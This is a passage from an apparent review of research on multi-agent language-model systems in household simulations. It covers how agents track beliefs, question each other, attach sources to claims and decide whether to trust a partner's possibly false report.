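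The 50.7 per cent is a fall in invalid actions, not in hallucinations. Invalid actions are those that break the rules, such as moving to a room that is not adjacent or using a cutter the agent doesn't have. Li and colleagues describe the actions that follow from imagined facts as "valid but infeasible", so a count of invalid actions may miss many of them. They did not count the imagined bombs.

The belief state also did not make the agents good at tracking false statements. In one case, Alpha told the team that it was moving to Room 8, which it could not reach. Its teammates could have noticed, because the game showed everyone's location. When the researchers asked Alpha whether its teammate Charlie was aware that Alpha knew what was in Room 8, the version with a belief state overlooked that it had never arrived there.

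Chu and colleagues found that written records also helped agents schedule meetings. A record of availability and of proposed and rejected times raised success by 15.5 to 26.5 points for three models and by one point for the fourth. Agents without this record saw only the recent conversation, so memory may again explain much of the gain.

### Recording who believes what

A plain list of beliefs doesn't show whether an agent saw an apple or only heard about it. CoBel-World, the system in *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration*, has a notation for this difference. It works in four steps, here for two agents called Alice and Bob:

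1. Before the task, Alice drafts a set of templates for beliefs and Bob reviews them. The templates cover matters such as which room an object is in, what an agent is holding and how much of a room an agent has explored.
2. After each observation or message, a language model fills in the templates. If Alice sees Bob holding a banana, her record becomes "Alice believes Bob holds the banana". If Bob writes "I found an apple in the bedroom", it becomes "Alice believes that Bob believes the apple is in the bedroom".
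3. The model predicts where the remaining objects are and what Bob will do next, and chooses a plan for Alice.
4. The model compares Alice's beliefs and plan with its estimate of Bob's. If a mismatch could cause serious trouble, such as both agents searching the living room, Alice sends Bob the facts he lacks along with her plan. Otherwise she acts without sending anything.

The nested form lets Alice record Bob's claim without accepting it, but the published prompts largely undo this advantage. A separate prompt extracts information from the same dialogue into Alice's own beliefs, so her record also contains "Alice believes the apple is in the bedroom", with nothing to show that she heard it from Bob.

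The comparison in the fourth step also detects differences between the agents' beliefs, not errors in them. If Alice wrongly believed that a kettle was in the entryway and Bob did not, the mismatch could prompt her to tell him it was there. Once both believed it, the comparison would no longer find a mismatch.

The researchers tested CoBel-World on two benchmarks. In TDW-MAT, agents carry objects to a bed within 3,000 frames of simulation. In C-WAH, they have up to 250 steps for household chores such as loading the dishwasher. The table compares CoBel-World with the better of two earlier language-model systems, CoELA and CaPo, whose agents message each other on fixed schedules or hold discussions after certain events:

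| Model | Objects delivered in TDW-MAT | Steps in C-WAH, text observations | Steps in C-WAH, camera images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 77.2% → 84.6% | 71.3 → 65.1 | 120.3 → 99.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 62.9% → 79.7% | 59.1 → 55.7 | 107.1 → 86.4 |
| GPT-4o | 80.7% → 85.1% | 59.9 → 52.3 | 98.7 → 71.3 |

According to its abstract, CoBel-World reduces communication by 64 to 79 per cent and improves efficiency by 4 to 28 per cent compared with the strongest baseline. The detailed averages give a slightly wider range for communication, from 61 to 84 per cent. The efficiency range leaves out a pair of conventional planners with no language model, which needed 101.6 steps in C-WAH with camera images, only about 2 per cent more than CoBel-World with Qwen. The communication figures cover only the text of messages, not the extra computation CoBel-World uses to work out beliefs.

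Most of the benefit seems to come from reasoning about the partner. With GPT-4o on C-WAH, the full system took 52 steps. Writing the beliefs in ordinary prose instead of templates raised this to 55, and removing the belief updates and predictions raised it to 68.

None of these tests measured how often the agents referred to things that neither had seen. The tests also did not include a pair of language-model agents that exchanged no messages, so the results do not show whether the remaining messages were better than none. The researchers published one logged example of each of four kinds of error but did not say how common the errors were. One example is the misread message about a bed in an office. In another, Bob announced that he would put a loaf of bread into an orange. Both objects had proper handles, so a search for invented handles would have missed this error.

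The other two examples concern where to search. Alice correctly believed that Bob was in an office but chose to go there anyway, duplicating his work. Bob predicted that Alice would go to the kitchen because food is usually kept there. The researchers count this as an error because the simulator places objects at random, although elsewhere they write that it places them realistically.

### Asking a question at the handover

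CoBel-World's messages mainly supply information that a partner lacks. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, AgentAsk, to question the information that agents pass to each other. For each message, AgentAsk determines whether to send a question, which of the two agents should receive it, and how to word it. The rest of the system stays the same.

The researchers based the design on errors in 824 logs from language-model teams. The most common kind, at 36.8 per cent, was a wrong intermediate result that later agents reused. Another 29.1 per cent were missing details, 27.3 per cent were references that two agents understood differently, and 6.8 per cent were tasks given to an agent without the right skills. The false claim about the kettle would count as a wrong intermediate result. In a house with several lamps, two agents could understand "the lamp" differently.

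The researchers first trained AgentAsk to imitate a stronger model's questions. They then used reinforcement learning to reward questions that needed no follow-up and correct final answers, and to penalize asking too often. Adding AgentAsk to four existing multi-agent systems raised average scores by 3.29 to 3.45 points, while using GPT-5 to ask the questions raised them by 4.40 to 4.69 points. The abstract reports gains of "up to 4.69%" for AgentAsk, but that figure matches GPT-5's largest average gain. It also reports an added delay below 10 per cent, whereas the detailed results show delays of up to 19 per cent.

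The researchers tested AgentAsk only on mathematics, general knowledge and programming, not on embodied tasks. It puts questions only to the agents, and it counts an error as resolved when no further question is needed. By this standard, one question resolved 75.4 per cent of wrong intermediate results and 58.3 per cent of ambiguous references. However, an agent that confidently repeats a mistake might also end the questioning, and the researchers acknowledge that clarification cannot remove hallucinations that arise inside an agent.

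The wording of the question would therefore matter in the kettle episode. If asked whether the kettle had moved, the robot might have said yes again. It would have found it harder to answer a request for the kettle's handle and the action that moved it, since it had neither.

### Keeping the source attached

A receiver could choose its questions better if each claim came with its source. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested whether agents keep this information when they pass a claim on. They took claims with insufficient available evidence from the fact-checking dataset FEVER and sent each one through a chain of five agents. Every agent had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next, although none had new evidence.

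In the ordinary version, each agent received only the previous agent's text. In the other version, it received a structured record containing the claim, whether evidence supported it, its source, the evidence itself and the history of its transmission. The table shows the results after the fifth agent:

| Chain | Measure | Text only | With provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model throughout | Claims with unchanged meaning | 62.7% | 97.0% |
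| Same model throughout | Share of output that was unsupported additions | 31.1% | 2.1% |
| Five different models | Claims with unchanged meaning | 31.3% | 95.7% |
| Five different models | Share of output that was unsupported additions | 59.0% | 2.9% |

Part of the improvement may come from the format, because an agent is more likely to copy a claim rather than reword it when filling in a form field than when writing a summary. Cao and Dou did not test the same form without the source information, and they leave the effect of each component to future work. The agents also sometimes damaged the records. In the chain of different models, the fourth agent, Mistral, kept all the required information in only 64.6 per cent of its outputs.

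The framework does not verify claims or block them, so an unsupported claim that reaches the fifth agent unchanged counts as a success. Cao and Dou did not use an embodied task or test whether the agents relied less on claims marked as unsupported. Gong and colleagues found that such warnings hardly helped.

Provenance may be more useful to a program than to a language model. In the kettle episode, a transmission history would have shown that the human was repeating the robot's own claim, and a simple rule could have stopped the robot from counting the repetition as confirmation.

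In the system from *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026), a language model judges agents' claims before they enter the team's shared memory. For each claim, an agent lists the supporting documents and any shared belief the claim depends on. The model can then admit the claim, keep it out of the shared memory, request more evidence or abstain. These agents work with documents, but a household agent could cite an entry in its action history in the same way.

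### When a report goes out of date

Even an honest report with a source can be wrong if someone has since moved the object. The household agents in *REVECA* (Seo, Noh and colleagues, 2024) check for this before acting on an old observation. Suppose Alice saw an apple in the kitchen some time ago and now plans to fetch it. A language model estimates where Bob has been since then, using what Alice has seen of him and what he has written. If he is unlikely to have touched the apple, she goes to fetch it; otherwise she asks him. If he confirms that he took it, she discards the plan and the stored location, and if he denies it, she goes ahead.

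REVECA therefore checks Alice's memory against what Bob tells her, without verifying that his claims match the actual state of the house. If Bob wrongly claimed to have taken the apple, Alice would discard a correct record. Bob's agent also announces each completed subgoal to its partners, and the procedure does not check those announcements either.

The measured benefit was small. With GPT-4o-mini on C-WAH, agents took 44.2 steps with the check and 45.8 without it. After the researchers added 20 irrelevant objects, agents took 53.4 steps with the check and 54.6 without it. With only ten episodes, differences of this size could be due to chance. Making the agents broadcast, before each action, everything they had seen gave similar results: 45.5 steps without the added objects and 52.1 with them.

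Frequent questions can also bother human partners. Twelve people worked with REVECA and with a version that always asked before acting. They found the constant questions disruptive and demotivating, partly because many had little to do with their current task.

Receivers could also let old information expire. The agents in *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026) keep only a fixed number of recent messages, to stop their memory growing without limit. This eventually removes false reports, along with true ones. Each agent's memory also contains its own inferences about the progress of the task, which could outlast the messages that prompted them.

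*Which Objects Stay?* (2026) describes a more selective method for a single robot that revisits the same place over hours or weeks. The method estimates the probability that each object on the robot's map will still be in its recorded position at the next visit. The researchers measure two mistakes, removing an object from the map when it is still there and keeping one that has gone. A receiver could store a partner's report in the same way, with a lower starting probability than it gives to something it has seen itself.

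Deleting old entries completely can remove information that is needed later. *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (2026) includes three households in which two periods of illness changed where people left things. One method kept a record of every room in which the robot had seen an object. It found 23 per cent of the displaced objects within three rooms on the first day of the first illness, and 85 per cent on the first day of the second. These percentages come from only 13 and 11 cases, but they suggest that outdated locations became useful again.

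### Accept, ask, look or wait

A receiver that doubts a report still has to decide whether checking is worth the trouble. Jian (2026), in *Where Do You Mean?*, proposes a system in which robots treat messages as uncertain testimony. Each robot compares acting, asking, sharing information and staying silent by their expected effect on the team's score, after subtracting the costs of time, movement and communication. Jian cites Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's fall in task success as a reason for this approach. The full experiments are still under way, but the main rule is simple:

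value of evidence = best expected result with the evidence − best expected result without it

A question is therefore worth asking only if some possible answer would change what the receiver does.

Suppose a task requires a cup to be in the kitchen, and the simulated human has not seen the kitchen. The robot reports that the cup is already there. The human can accept this and start its next job, ask the robot how it knows, walk to the kitchen and look, or wait in case the robot corrects itself.

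The rules in *Discovery-Probability Graph Planning for Embodied Agents in Tasks with Hidden Cooperation Requirements* (2026) provide one way to count the steps lost to a question. An agent that sends a message cannot start a physical action in that step, and the message arrives with the partner's next observation. When the human asks the robot a question, the human loses one step asking and another waiting for the reply, and the robot loses one replying, for a total of three.

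The other numbers are invented for illustration. A trip to the kitchen and back takes 12 steps, and waiting means doing nothing for five. If the human believes a false report, the agents discover the mistake in a final check and lose 40 steps crossing the house again. A question exposes a false report half the time, and waiting exposes it a quarter of the time. The table leaves out the work of moving the cup, which is the same in every case:

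| Response | Steps lost if the report is true | Steps lost if it is false | Average if 20% of such reports are false | Average if 50% are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 40 | 8 | 20 |
| Ask | 3 | 3 if the robot admits the mistake, 43 if not | 7 | 13 |
| Look | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Wait | 5 | 5 if the robot corrects itself, 45 if not | 11 | 20 |

If *p* is the probability that the report is false, accepting it adds 40*p* steps on average, asking adds 3 + 20*p*, and looking always adds 12. Accepting adds the fewest steps when *p* is below 15 per cent, asking when *p* is between 15 and 45 per cent, and looking when *p* is higher. If the robot always repeats its claim when asked, asking is a waste of time, and the human should accept the report when *p* is below 30 per cent and look when it is higher.

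Without a final check, a false report can make the whole task fail. If the team values a completed task at 400 steps, looking is better than accepting whenever *p* exceeds 3 per cent (12 ÷ 400). Some pairs in PARTNR had no final check, because they stopped once both agents had agreed that a phase was complete. They too had enough steps to look. At the pace of the kettle episode, a return trip between the entryway and the dining room would take about 700 steps, or 7 per cent of a 10,000-step budget.

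Waiting never gives the lowest loss with these numbers, but a short wait can be worthwhile when a correction is likely. The kettle robot, for example, contradicted its own claim after one step.

The hardest number to obtain is *p*. Chu and Huang gave their models this kind of information, but a household agent would have to estimate it. The agent could keep a tally of which earlier claims turned out to be true, but only for the claims it had checked. Even a check may be inconclusive, because a closed cabinet in C-WAH hides its contents until an agent opens it. The human could see an empty counter and wrongly conclude that the robot had made up the cup.

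A false report also does less harm if the human needs the cup somewhere else, such as on the dining table. A human who accepts the report then goes to the kitchen and can see whether the cup is there. If the report is false, the human wastes a 12-step trip instead of losing 40 steps or failing the task. Claims that a step is finished, or that a room contains nothing useful, are more dangerous because they remove the receiver's reason to go and look. A receiver that can make only a few checks should use them on claims like these.
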